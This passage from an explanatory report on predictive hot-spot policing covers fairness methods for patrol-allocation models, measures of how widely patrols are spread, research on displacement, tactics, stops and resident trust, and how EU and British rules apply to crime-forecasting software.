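Other methods aim directly at how patrols fall on different racial groups. One adds a fairness penalty when the model is learning from past crime. Mohler and other researchers proposed a method of this kind in 2018. Normally, the software looks for the settings that best fit the crime data. With a penalty, it looks for the settings that maximize

$$\ell - \lambda\,(q - p)^2$$

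where $\ell$ measures how well the model fits the data, $q$ is the share of patrols that a group's neighborhoods would get, and $p$ is the share that the department considers fair. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters. At zero, the result is the ordinary model, and as $\lambda$ grows, the model gives up more accuracy to close the gap.

The loss in crime prevention depends heavily on where the high-scoring cells are. Suppose A and B are in one neighborhood, C, D and E are in another, and each neighborhood should get half of the patrols. The list becomes A and C, with 0.58 expected crimes, so the loss is tiny. If C were in the first neighborhood instead, the list would be A and D, and the loss would be 32 percent.

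The criminologist Andrew Wheeler has proposed leaving the forecasts alone and putting a limit on the choice of places. A computer then searches for the list that captures the most crime without exceeding the limit. With $s_i$ as the score of cell $i$, $x_i$ as the share of weeks it is on the list and $b_i$ as the share of people stopped there who belong to a minority group, the problem for the five cells is

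$$\text{maximize } \sum_i s_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i = 2,\quad 0 \le x_i \le 1,\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i b_i x_i \le L$$

Suppose 80 percent of the people stopped in A and B are Black, compared with 30 percent in the other three cells, and officers make the same number of stops on every patrol. If patrols always go to A and B, 80 percent of the people stopped are Black. If $L$ limits that share to 60 percent, the best schedule is to patrol A every week, C in four weeks out of five, and B in the fifth. This captures 0.582 crimes, a loss of about 1 percent.

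A limit leaves the meaning of the forecasts unchanged, and officials can see how much crime prevention is lost each time they tighten it. A penalty changes the scores themselves, so a low score may no longer mean that the model expects little crime. Neither method necessarily reduces repeated targeting, though, and in the example A is still on the list every week.

Both methods also need data on race, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues advise departments to use demographic data only to check whether a program affects poor and minority communities differently. A department that follows this advice could still compare how several race-blind lists affect each group and then choose among them.

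### The prediction tradeoff curve

A prediction tradeoff curve plots the share of a city's crime that falls in the cells on a patrol list against the share of the city's area those cells cover. The curve climbs steeply at first, because the worst cells are added first, and then flattens. Its slope at any point shows how much crime the next cell would add. Analysts can draw one curve for each method to see how much more crime a list misses at the same coverage when it spreads patrols over the whole city.

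Fitzpatrick and colleagues drew one curve for a list of only chronic hot spots and another for an equal mix of chronic and temporary ones. Between 0.5 and 1 percent coverage, the curves were about 1.5 percentage points apart.

The field trial helps to explain why the gap was small. The comparison group had 80 serious violent crimes at chronic hot spots and 15 at temporary ones. Doubling these figures to cover both halves of every zone gives 190 crimes in 72 cells a week, or 13 percent of the city's total. The 36 chronic cells had about 11 percent and the 36 temporary cells about 2 percent. If chronic hot spots alone would have captured 1.5 points more, the next 36 chronic cells, which the temporary ones replaced, must have had only about 3.5 percent. These figures are rough because the curves and the trial cover different years.

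The 1.5 points equal about 22 crimes a year, not all of which patrols would have prevented. If patrols prevent a quarter of serious violent crime wherever they go, as the trial's overall result suggests, a program covering 1 percent of the city would prevent about 48 crimes a year with the mix and about 53 with chronic hot spots alone. The mix would prevent as many only if the percentage reduction in crime were about 1.7 times as large at temporary hot spots as at the chronic ones they replaced. In the trial, it was about 1.4 times as large, but that estimate is very uncertain.

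A department can also spread patrols by choosing a different model. One of the Pittsburgh neural networks was 6 percent less accurate than the moving average, with a score of 1.23, but its entropy was 8.42 bits, which is equivalent to about four times the moving average's effective number of cells. A simple self-exciting model had the lowest accuracy, 0.87, and an entropy of only 6.34 bits, so a department that chose it would get less accurate predictions and more concentrated patrols than with the neural network.

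Quotas by police district can lose more crime prevention, because they send patrols to places with very little crime to prevent. In the Philadelphia experiment, the software had to pick three cells a day in every district. During the violent-crime phase, the busiest of the five comparison districts had 68 violent crimes in the relevant shifts over three months, and the quietest had 11. The quietest district had none on 82 of the 92 days, but the software still had to pick three cells there. Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) note in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* that both the district quota and the random element made the forecasts less accurate.

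### Do patrols wear off?

The calculations so far assume that a patrol is as effective in its thirtieth week at a place as in its first. If patrols become less effective over time, rotating them reduces crime prevention by less than calculated, and might even prevent more crime than patrolling a fixed list of places.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2009 trial in Philadelphia, in which new recruits patrolled 60 violent hot spots on foot. Violent crime fell by 23 percent compared with similar places. Sorg, Haberman and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the trial in *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* and found that the effect faded during the patrols in places that had them for 22 weeks, but not in places that had them for 12.

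They explain this with a theory from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman. When patrols begin, offenders overestimate their chance of being caught. After a while, they learn how the patrols work and start offending again. Sherman advised keeping crackdowns short and moving them at random among many places.

A later paper by Sorg, Wood and colleagues, *Explaining Dosage Diffusion During Hot Spot Patrols*, suggests that the officers' behavior changed too, with more of their work taking place outside their assigned areas as the trial went on. Some were bored, some were following offenders who had moved around the corner, and some wanted arrests and stops to show their supervisors. On average, they covered an area 0.13 square miles larger than the one they were assigned. The paper also concludes that patrols should be short-term and rotate at random.

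This evidence is limited because the 22-week and 12-week patrols began on different dates, when two groups of recruits graduated, so patrol length was not the only difference between the places. Officers were also there for 80 hours a week, about 20 times as long as at a Pittsburgh hot spot. Offenders may take much longer to get used to 15-minute visits from a patrol car.

In the trial, crime in the patrolled areas was no lower than in the comparison areas after the patrols ended. Rotation may keep patrols effective, but a street probably loses most of the protection soon after they leave.

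### Fewer long visits or more short ones

A department that spreads patrols over more places also has to decide how long each visit should last. The usual advice is about 15 minutes, based on a 1995 analysis by Christopher Koper. He used 17,000 observations of police in Minneapolis to study how long a hot spot stayed free of crime and disorder after officers left. Visits had to last about 10 minutes to do better than a car driving through, and the benefit stopped growing after about 15 minutes.

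*Frequency Vs. Length of Hot Spots Patrols* (Williams and Coupe, 2017) tested this advice at seven hot spots in Birmingham, England. Each day, a random draw determined whether officers should make three 15-minute visits or nine 5-minute visits to each hot spot. Officers actually made about 2.5 visits of nearly 10 minutes on long-visit days and 5 visits of 5 minutes on short-visit days, for totals of 24 and 26 minutes.

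On long-visit days, the seven hot spots together averaged 0.561 crimes and reports of antisocial behavior, 19.5 percent fewer than the 0.697 on short-visit days. Williams and Coupe report this difference as statistically significant, but their test appears to count each day seven times, once per hot spot, even though the averages are for all seven combined. With a sample of 100 days, a difference at least this large would occur by chance nearly 40 percent of the time. The trial recorded only 62 incidents, so it is weak evidence for long visits.

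Officers need at least enough time to visit the predicted areas. The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment randomly split 20 police districts into four groups. In the first, officers heard about the day's predicted cells at roll call and went there when they could. In the second, a marked car also spent the shift on those cells. The third group had an unmarked car instead, and the fourth did not get the predictions.

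The marked cars reduced property crime by an estimated 31 percent in and around the cells, and by 40 percent in the eight hours after the shift. Neither the unmarked cars nor telling officers about the cells had a meaningful effect. The estimates are imprecise because the areas in the five comparison districts had only 68 property crimes in three months. Still, the results suggest that listing more places won't help if officers don't have time to go to them.

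### When crime moves next door

If patrols push crime onto nearby streets, concentrating them prevents less crime than it seems to and harms the people on those streets. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019) studied this in Bogotá with one of the largest trials of hot-spot patrols. Of 1,919 street segments with security problems, the police increased patrol time on 756 from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. Some segments got better lighting and cleaning instead, or as well.

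Crime fell slightly on the treated streets, but the decrease was not statistically significant after adjusting for effects on neighboring streets. Property crime appeared to move nearby. The estimated citywide effect was an increase of about 800 reported crimes, or 2 percent, though the data are also consistent with no change. The results rule out a citywide fall of more than 2 to 3 percent.

The estimates were 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who sees a patrol goes to another street, while someone who is stopped from hitting a person in anger may never do it. If so, displacement is a smaller worry for a program like Pittsburgh's, which targeted serious violence, though some robberies could still move elsewhere.

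The finding seems to contradict the Campbell review, which found that benefits usually spread to nearby streets. Blattman and colleagues point out that the typical hot-spot study has fewer than 30 places in each group and often measures effects only one or two blocks away, so it could miss small increases spread over many streets. Braga and colleagues criticize the Bogotá trial, arguing that treated and comparison streets were so close together that patrols probably affected both, and that the study's property crime category included robberies, which are violent crimes.

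The Bogotá patrols stayed on the same streets for all eight months, so the trial can't show whether rotation would reduce displacement. Offenders might find it harder to avoid patrols that move at random. But if crime moves next door and returns when the patrols leave, rotation would also move the displaced crime around the city. In Philadelphia, the displacement from the foot patrols faded within three months after the patrols ended, and Sorg and colleagues think the offenders may have returned to their old areas.

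### How thin is too thin?

Spreading patrols over a year is very different from spreading them over a single day. If a department rotates 36 patrols a week among 216 cells, each cell gets a full patrol schedule one week in six. If it patrols all 216 cells every day, each cell gets a sixth of that patrol time each day.

Pittsburgh's officers provided about 21 hours of extra patrol a day. The table shows the effect of spreading that time over more hot spots.

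| Cells on the list each day | Share of the city's area | Patrol time per cell per day |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (the actual program) | 0.5% | 35.5 minutes |
| 72 | 1% | 18 minutes |
| 108 | 1.5% | 12 minutes |
| 216 | 3% | 6 minutes |

With 108 cells, officers could visit each cell once a day for longer than Koper's 10 minutes, but with 216 they could do so only every other day. These estimates leave out the extra time spent driving between more places. In Birmingham, officers asked to make nine short visits a day complained that they spent more time traveling than patrolling.

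More officer time would help, but Pittsburgh had little to spare. The program was meant to use about half of patrol officers' discretionary time, and they made only 62 percent of the planned number of patrols. Fitzpatrick and colleagues warn that adding hot spots under these conditions would spread officers too thinly to prevent crime. They also warn that a longer list can increase repeated targeting if the added cells are chronic ones that stay on the list.

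Patrols over large areas can reduce crime if there are enough of them. The College of Policing's *Increasing police patrols over large areas* (2025) summarizes a review of 17 studies, which found that crime fell by an average of 9 percent where police increased patrols across whole beats, neighborhoods or districts. Doubling the patrols was associated with a 14 percent fall.

But doubling patrols everywhere would take a very large number of officers. The Pittsburgh program used about half a percent of officers' paid time. If the effect is proportional to the increase in patrol, spreading those hours evenly over the city would prevent about one serious violent crime a year. If officers spend only a third of their paid time on patrol, the increase is three times as large and would prevent about three. The hot-spot program prevented an estimated 24.

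Places can also have too little crime for patrols to reduce. In *The Philadelphia Foot Patrol Experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taniguchi and colleagues (2011) found that foot patrols significantly reduced violence only where it was initially above a certain level. Williams and Coupe describe another Birmingham trial that had 50 patrolled and 50 comparison hot spots. Crime and disorder fell by 40 percent at busy and medium hot spots but rose considerably at the quietest ones.

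## What can dispersion measures miss?

Entropy, the footprint and the Gini of selections depend only on how often each cell is on the list, so they miss who lives there, how much danger those people face and what officers do when they arrive. Low dispersion therefore doesn't prove over-policing, because violence itself may cluster in a few places. Over-policing is also possible when patrols are spread over many cells, because those cells may all be in the same neighborhoods, or officers may spend the patrols stopping people for no good reason.

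### Concentrated patrols for concentrated violence

Suppose two of the invented city's 100 cells each have ten serious violent crimes a year, and the other 98 have 20 in total. Suppose also that a week on the patrol list prevents a quarter of a cell's violence that week. If the fixed program covers the two violent cells all year, it prevents five crimes. If the rotating program includes them among its 52 cells, it prevents about 0.3. The rotating program has the higher entropy, at 5.70 bits compared with 1 for the fixed program, but it prevents very little of the violence in the two worst cells.

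Fitzpatrick and colleagues use dispersion as a measure of equity, but they describe the ultimate aim as a high and equal level of public safety for everyone. When some areas are much more dangerous than others, making them equally safe requires more patrols in the more dangerous ones.

Critics reply that nobody knows how unequal the danger is, because the police produce the figures. In their review of hot-spot policing, *A race-centered critique of place-based research and policing*, Brunson, Vélez and Tapia (2024) warn that choosing hot spots from police data can produce a feedback loop. They describe a study of drug arrests in Newark, New Jersey, where officers singled out corner stores, takeout restaurants and housing complexes because of anecdotes they heard at roll call or their previous arrests there. Calls from the public aren't neutral either. Call takers decide how to classify each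 call and often settle the matter without sending anyone, and people in poor neighborhoods may call the police because they have nobody else to call.

This objection, like the feedback loop, is much stronger for drug crime than for shootings and robberies. Brunson and colleagues acknowledge there is little evidence of under-reporting by Black victims of violent crime, and they don't ask for fewer police in high-crime neighborhoods. A short, stable list of hot spots is therefore easier to defend if it is based on reports of serious violence rather than on arrests.

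A department could have a police-to-crime ratio of 1 everywhere and still arrest Black and White residents at different rates. Neil and MacDonald (2022), in *Where Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Policing Come From*, studied arrests in six American cities from 2014 to 2019. About 5 percent of block groups typically had about 40 percent of the arrests, and the 5 percent with the most crime commonly accounted for about 30 percent of the gap between Black and White arrest rates. Neil and MacDonald think cities should reduce such gaps where they can, even when every arrest is legally justified.

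### Very different maps with the same score

Entropy stays the same if you move the selected cells to other parts of the city, because it depends only on each cell's share of selections. Suppose the invented city has ten neighborhoods of ten cells each, with equal populations, and four of the neighborhoods are mostly Black. Program A rotates through all 40 cells in those four neighborhoods. Program B selects 26 cells four times each, and ten of the 26 are in those neighborhoods.

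| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection entropy (bits) | 5.30 | 4.70 |
| Footprint | 40% | 26% |
| Effective number of neighborhoods | 4 | 9.8 |
| Share of patrols in mostly Black neighborhoods, which have 40% of residents | 100% | 38% |

Program A is more dispersed by both cell-level measures, even though six neighborhoods get no patrols. Calculating the effective number for neighborhoods as well as cells reveals the clustering. Only the last row shows which residents get the patrols.

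Sending patrols to whiter areas doesn't necessarily reduce over-policing of Black people. New York's police have to record even low-level encounters, in which officers approach people who are free to leave. The Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* found higher encounter rates in precincts with more Black residents. But the racial disparity was larger in precincts with more White residents, where officers were much more likely to approach Black people than White people. A city that moved patrols into those precincts would get a better dispersion score, but Black people there might receive most of the extra police attention.

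### More people under police attention

Pittsburgh has about 300,000 residents, or about 42 per grid cell. If the hot spots had average populations, the temporary half of the program brought extra patrols to about 27,000 people over the year, five times as many as the chronic half, which covered about 5,400.

Dispersing patrols exposes more people to them, which is good if the patrols protect people and bad if they harass them. Suppose officers make 100 pointless stops a year. If they patrol one block, they might stop the same 20 people five times each. If they rotate among blocks, they might stop 100 people once each. Which is worse depends on how much harm a first stop does compared with each repeat stop.

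Police Professional's *Popular patrols* (2017) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and 16 other organizations condemned systems that direct police to particular areas, saying they intensify enforcement in Black neighborhoods where it is already heavy. In *Does Hot Spots Policing Inevitably Lead to Unfair and Abusive Police Practices*, however, the criminologist David Weisburd argues that focusing on a few streets should reduce the number of people whose lives the police intervene in. He treats aggressive tactics, such as New York's mass stops, as a separate problem.

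Weisburd is probably right that concentrating patrols protects people if the alternative is a crackdown on an entire neighborhood, since a few blocks contain fewer people. But concentration doesn't protect anyone if the alternative is ordinary patrol with few stops.

### Scores that depend on the analyst's choices

The effective number depends on the size of the areas counted, and police define hot spots at very different sizes. *Police Activities and Community Views of Police in Crime Hot Spots* (2022) covers two American cities where hot spots averaged 0.1 and 0.28 square miles. A hot spot of 0.28 square miles would hold about 31 of Pittsburgh's cells, so a program that patrolled only that hot spot, evenly, would have an effective number of 1 if counted in hot spots and about 31 if counted in cells.

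Dispersion measured across large areas can miss repeated patrols of the same places within them. Pittsburgh's list had six hot spots in each of the six police zones every week, so the Gini coefficient across zones was 0. It would have been 0 even if the same 36 cells had stayed on the list all year.

Dispersion measures can rise when a program adds patrols without reducing them anywhere. If the fixed program in the invented city adds two more permanent cells, which are then on the list every week, its footprint doubles from 2 to 4 percent and its entropy rises from 1 bit to 2. The original two cells still get as many patrols as before.

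**The length of the period** affects the estimate of need as well as the count of patrols. Suppose a place has 40 violent crimes in a year but only four in the last 90 days, while patrols everywhere and crime in the rest of the city hold steady. Its police-to-crime ratio is about 2.5 times as high if you use the 90 days. Philadelphia had this problem when it used a year of violent crime data to choose places for an experiment. In almost half of the areas where teams were supposed to analyze and solve the local violence problem, officers looked at recent figures and reported that violence was not the main problem.

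### Targets met on paper

A department can reach a required dispersion score by listing more places, whether or not officers patrol them. If officers in the invented city's mixed program patrol only the permanent cell, the list still has an effective number of 14.4, but the actual patrols have an effective number of 1.

This can happen without officers cheating. In a trial in 102 hot spots during the pandemic, Taylor, a researcher at NORC at the University of Chicago, and colleagues concluded that officers in one of the two cities had probably paid less attention to assigned places with less crime. A department would add those same places to increase its dispersion, so it could meet a target based on the list by adding the assignments officers are most likely to skip. Patrol logs or GPS data are harder to inflate, but they can also mislead, as Los Angeles's parked cars show.

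### What officers do when they get there

The best comparison of tactics comes from an experiment at 81 violent hot spots in Philadelphia in 2010 and 2011, described in *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* (Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2015). Police commanders sorted the hot spots into three groups of 27, according to which tactic seemed suitable. In each group, 20 randomly chosen places received the tactic, and the other seven received ordinary policing for comparison.

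| Tactic | What officers did | Change in violent crime compared with the seven comparison places | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot patrol | Walked the area for at least eight hours a day, five days a week | −5% | −29% to +28% |
| Problem-solving | Analyzed local problems and worked with residents and other agencies, between 911 calls | +16% | −18% to +63% |
| Offender-focused policing | Watched, talked to and sometimes arrested people believed to be repeat violent offenders | −42% | −59% to −19% |

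Police used each of the three tactics at 20 places for at least 12 weeks, so a dispersion score based on the list of places would have been about the same for all three. Offender-focused policing did not significantly increase pedestrian or car stops. Groff and colleagues suggest that officers who know whom they are looking for have less reason to stop other people.

The 42 percent estimate is probably too high. The researchers calculated that their test of offender-focused policing had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction, and when a weak test does produce a significant result, it usually overstates the effect. The teams also differed in more than their tactics. Unlike the offender-focused teams, the problem-solving teams had to answer 911 calls, and at least eight of them switched to nonviolent problems.

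The same tactic can produce very different policing. In Philadelphia's earlier foot patrol trial, rookies increased pedestrian stops by 64 percent. In the later experiment, the foot patrols included veteran officers and did not significantly increase police activity.

In early 2009, Jacksonville, Florida, randomly assigned 83 violent hot spots to saturation patrols, to problem-solving teams that avoided enforcement where possible, or to no change. *Can Policing Increase Participation?* (Naftel, 2025) reports that police presence rose by similar amounts under both tactics. But saturation patrols raised stops and arrests by 85 percent, and officers on the problem-solving teams were far less likely to stop or arrest people.

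Training can also change what officers do at a hot spot. *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in several cities in which some hot-spot officers learned to treat people more fairly and respectfully. The trained officers made many fewer arrests than officers without the training, and crime at their hot spots fell by 14 percent relative to the others. Residents there were less likely to think that police harassed people or used unnecessary force. A follow-up, *Does a rising tide lift all boats?* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2026), found no significant difference between racial and ethnic groups in how much the training improved officers' behavior toward them.

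The four arrests during Pittsburgh's patrols and the surge in Jacksonville could therefore have occurred with any dispersion score. Changing officers' instructions would probably do more to help a department avoid the harm of over-policing than changing where they patrol.

### Stops, crime and health

Supporters of frequent stops argue that they reduce crime. *Police stops to reduce crime*, a systematic review of 40 studies, found significant reductions in areas where police made more stops, though only one of the studies was a randomized trial. By contrast, *COPS on Dots Doing What?* (Haberman, 2015), which followed 169 high-crime blocks and intersections in Philadelphia for five years, found that more pedestrian stops in a month went with more violence in that month and the next. Officers may have gone where they expected trouble, but Haberman also considers the possibility that heavy enforcement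 keeps law-abiding people off the street, where they would otherwise deter crime.

Police stops seem to harm the people stopped. The same review of 40 studies found that they had significantly higher odds of mental and physical health problems, more negative views of the police and more self-reported offending. The association with mental health was much stronger for young people than for adults. *'I can see that it's bad for them'* summarizes a separate review of 11 studies of Black Americans, which found that those who had encountered the police were nearly twice as likely to report poor mental health.

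People in poor mental health may also attract more police attention, which would produce the same pattern. *Assessing the Effect of First-time Police Contact on Internalizing Problems Among Youth* notes that many studies cannot rule this out because of long gaps between their surveys. It also cites a study that followed the same people over time and found them more distressed on the day after a stop. That design rules out stable differences between people as the explanation, so stops probably cause some distress, though the long-term effect is much less certain.

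Braga (2024) notes in *Disorder policing to reduce crime* that a growing number of descriptive studies also link aggressive enforcement of minor offenses to wider racial disparities in arrests.

### Do residents lose trust?

Most trials have found that extra policing at hot spots doesn't change residents' views of the police. Ratcliffe, Groff and colleagues (2015) mailed surveys to residents before and after the Philadelphia tactics experiment, and *Citizens' reactions to hot spots policing* reports no measurable change under any of the three tactics. Experiments in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, and three California cities also found no effect.

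The main exception is a short-term loss of trust in St. Louis County, Missouri. Kochel and Weisburd repeatedly surveyed people at 71 hot spots there for *Assessing community consequences of implementing hot spots policing in residential areas*. Views later recovered, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Problem-solving did not cause this short-term tension.

Some residents welcome the patrols. Uding, Kuen and Dong report in their brief *Potential for Informal Social Control at Crime Hot Spots* that most people surveyed on hot-spot streets in Phoenix wanted more police on their block. In Jacksonville, Naftel found that voter turnout rose by about three percentage points at the hot spots with extra police, and that the increase was about the same under saturation patrols and problem-solving. He thinks the presence of officers reassured people who were worried about crime. Turnout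 is an indirect measure of trust, and people can also vote because they are angry, though he found no signs of a backlash.

Surveys that show no change in opinion are weaker evidence than they look, because patrols can't change the opinions of people who don't notice them. *Police Activities and Community Views of Police in Crime Hot Spots* points out that in several trials, residents of the patrolled places did not report seeing more police than residents elsewhere.

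Averages can also hide a serious loss of trust among a few people. If officers stop 3 percent of residents, and trust among those people falls by 20 points on a 100-point scale, the neighborhood's average falls by 0.6 points, which no ordinary survey would detect. This may be why the review of 40 studies found worse attitudes among people police had stopped but no change in the community as a whole.

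Brunson and colleagues add that the surveys don't deliberately seek out young Black men, who have the most contact with police. They cite an ethnography of Operation Impact, a New York program that sent large numbers of officers to hot spots, in which residents described fear and restricted movement. They also warn that heavy-handed policing may leave people feeling alienated or violated even when arrests and complaints don't increase significantly.

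People's trust in the police varies with the type of policing they report seeing. *Police Activities and Community Views of Police in Crime Hot Spots* reports interviews with 1,082 people who lived or worked in 102 hot spots. Those who saw more patrols or friendly conversations had more trust in the police, and those who saw more searches, stops and arrests had less. The interviews took place at one point in time, so part of this pattern may exist because people who already distrusted the police noticed more arrests.

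None of these trials varied how widely patrols were spread, so they can't show whether rotation would protect trust. They do suggest that a patrol car on the street is less of a problem than frequent stops.

### What to measure alongside dispersion

| Missing from a dispersion score | Measure to add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What officers do | Stops, searches, arrests, use of force and complaints, by area and racial group | Too rare to compare single cells, and many people never complain |
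| Who gets the patrols | Patrol minutes per resident, by area and racial group | Misleading where few people live but many shop or work |
| How much protection people need | Victimization surveys, plus hospital and ambulance records | Surveys are too small to rank single cells |
| What other areas lose | Police response times in areas that aren't selected | Leaves out people who don't call |

Counts of stops, arrests, force and complaints should include encounters below the level of a formal stop. In New York, 98 percent of the encounters that officers documented were at the lowest level, so a report on formal stops alone would miss nearly all of them. Dividing the counts by patrol time separates the effect of sending more officers from the effect of how they behave. Chen and colleagues suggest using police presence as a benchmark in this way. In the six cities where they had arrest data,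 police made on average 24 percent more arrests per hour in neighborhoods with a much larger share of Black residents, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. A higher rate may reflect more serious crime, so it is a reason to look at the arrests but doesn't prove bias.

Uses of force and complaints are so rare that a single cell will usually have none in a year. Departments can add up the counts from all the selected cells and compare them with counts from the cells just below the cutoff, which have similar crime but no extra patrols.

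Patrol minutes per resident can be misleading in places with few residents and many visitors. At 42 residents per cell and 35.5 minutes of patrol a day for each cell on the list, Pittsburgh's chronic hot spots got about 43 minutes of patrol per resident over the year, and the temporary ones got about nine. The true figure would be much higher for a nightlife strip with five residents, even though most of the people who met the officers lived elsewhere. Such areas need an estimate of the number of people present during patrol hours, for example from phone location data.

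**Victimization surveys** include crimes that nobody reported, as Bogotá's did. *Effects of hot spot policing on community experiences and perceptions* describes a trial that surveyed people in 102 hot spots about victimization and their views of the police. The sample has to be large. If researchers interview ten people in a hot spot and two have been victims, the true share could be from about 5 to 50 percent. Pooling similar places and deliberately recruiting young men both help. Brunson and colleagues also recommend emergency medical records, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to call the police.

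Response times outside the hot spots are the most direct check on whether concentrated patrols leave other people waiting. A department can compare the times before and after a program starts, separately for selected and unselected areas and for urgent and less urgent calls. It should look at the slowest calls as well as the median, because if the median stays at seven minutes but the slowest tenth of calls goes from over 20 minutes to over 30, the median will not show that some people have lost a lot of protection. Dispatch systems usually record when each call came in and when officers arrived, so most departments could make this comparison with data they already have.

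## Which rules require police to check for over-concentration?

None of the main rules on predictive policing in the European Union, Britain or the United States requires police to measure how concentrated their patrols are. The EU regulates software that predicts who will commit crimes much more strictly than software that predicts where crimes will happen. British police must consider racial equality, but most of their guidance on AI is voluntary. American cities that acted on predictive policing either banned it or gave the city council a say over it. The Pittsburgh researchers recommend regular independent reports on patrols, arrests and use of force, but departments don't have to follow that recommendation.

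| Rule | Does it apply to hot-spot forecasts? | Does it require a measure of concentration? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on predicting individual offending | No, unless a place's score feeds into a person's | No | In force since February 2025 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI | No, according to draft guidelines | No | Delayed until December 2027 |
| British equality duty | Yes | No | In force |
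| British transparency standard for algorithms | Voluntary for police forces | No | Mandatory only for central government |
| Pittsburgh ordinance | Yes, for new programs | No | Passed in 2020 |

### The EU ban on predicting individual offending

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that assess how likely a person is to commit a crime when the systems rely solely on profiling the person or judging their personality traits. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

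Several EU countries have adopted predictive policing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but the Act's ban generally does not cover hot-spot forecasts. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that place-based prediction does not, in principle, assess a specific individual. In their example, which closely resembles the Pittsburgh program, software scores the areas of a city using past crime rates and street maps, and police use the scores to decide where to send more or fewer patrols. The guidelines are not binding, but this reading fits the text of the ban, which is about the risk that a person will offend.

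The exception is a system that uses a place's score to profile a person. The ban does not apply to a program that ranks a city's grid cells if police use the ranking only to plan patrols. But suppose another program rates each resident's chance of committing a robbery and adds points for living in a top-ranked cell. The Commission would treat that program as person-based, and the ban would normally apply if the rating rested only on profiling.

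EU law therefore recognizes that living in a high-crime area can count unfairly against someone, but only when a computer links the address to a person. The ban does not cover an officer who is quicker to stop people because the map shows they are in a hot spot, though that officer may be making much the same inference.

### The EU's high-risk category

AI systems that the Act allows can still count as high-risk, and high-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data governance and human oversight. Article 15 adds a requirement that would suit hot-spot forecasting well. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the data the system uses later. The Act calls this a feedback loop, and Ensign and colleagues modeled the same problem with their urn.

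However, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does not class hot-spot forecasts as high-risk if they do not profile individuals. It gives "predictive crime mapping systems" that score neighborhoods as an example. Software that schedules patrol shifts is also not high-risk. The law-enforcement part of the high-risk list covers systems that assess people as possible offenders, victims or suspects, along with lie detectors and tools that evaluate evidence.

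The Commission reasons that a system using only group-level data processes no personal data and so profiles nobody. It gives the example of software that rates the terrorism threat in a government district as low, moderate or substantial, a rating that applies equally to everyone there.

A focus on individuals makes sense if the worry is a wrong score that stays with a particular person. It fits over-policing badly, because over-policing affects people through where they live. Someone whose street is on the patrol list all year gets the same extra patrols whether or not the software has her name. EU data-protection law for police has a similar gap, since it governs personal data, and burglary counts per grid cell usually contain none.

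Under the draft, the Commission treats several AI systems as a single system if they work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. So a police force could not avoid the high-risk duties by buying its crime map from one company and its scores for individuals from another, if the two were set up to work together.

The European Commission published the draft guidelines for consultation on May 19, 2026, so the final version could differ. But the Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a legal amendment called a delegated act. Revising the guidelines probably wouldn't be enough to make hot-spot forecasts high-risk.

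Even the systems on the list have more time to comply. In June 2026, the European Parliament announced final approval of a law postponing parts of the Act, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The deadline for the category that includes police systems moved back 16 months, to December 2, 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

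### Britain's equality duty

The public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010 is the British rule that comes closest to requiring a check for over-concentration. Police forces and other public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its facial recognition trials because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

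The same reasoning could well apply to patrol software. A force that had never looked at who lives in its hot spots would struggle to show that it had considered racial equality. But the duty does not specify what to measure, how often, or what result would be unacceptable. One assessment before a program starts might satisfy the duty, even though feedback and repeated targeting build up over months.

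The duty also protects groups of people, not places. If a force patrolled the same ten streets all year and their residents matched the city's population by race, age and sex, the duty would give it little reason to examine the concentration.

### Voluntary guidance for British police

According to Jorgensen and colleagues, Britain's approach to AI in policing is led by the police themselves and is mostly voluntary. The National Police Chiefs' Council's 2025 *AI Playbook for Policing* advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to make sure that evaluations capture racial disparities. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the playbook offers little guidance on how to do this, and that forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

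The government also has an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools. It became mandatory for central government departments in December 2024, but not for police forces. As of 2025, police forces had published only two records for tools of any kind, although Amnesty International UK counted more than 30 forces that had used crime prediction or profiling. Even a complete set of records would describe what the tools are for but might not show where they sent officers.

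The standard may apply to the national knife-crime map, because the Home Office is a central government department. A police force that built its own map would not have to publish a record, so the public could know more about the national map than about the one that directs patrols on their street.

In Britain's Police Race Action Plan, launched in 2022, police leaders promised that forces would explain or reform racial disparities in the use of powers such as stop and search and Tasers. This could expose some of the harm from badly run patrols, but the plan does not cover new technology, so it does not commit forces to linking those disparities to the places an algorithm picked.

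Amnesty International UK has called for a ban on predictive policing, arguing that the forecasts repeat the bias in police records. Participants in a workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues were less opposed to hot-spot forecasts. They were 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics, working in mixed groups. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, meaning that police should use it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated predictions about individuals called them unacceptable.

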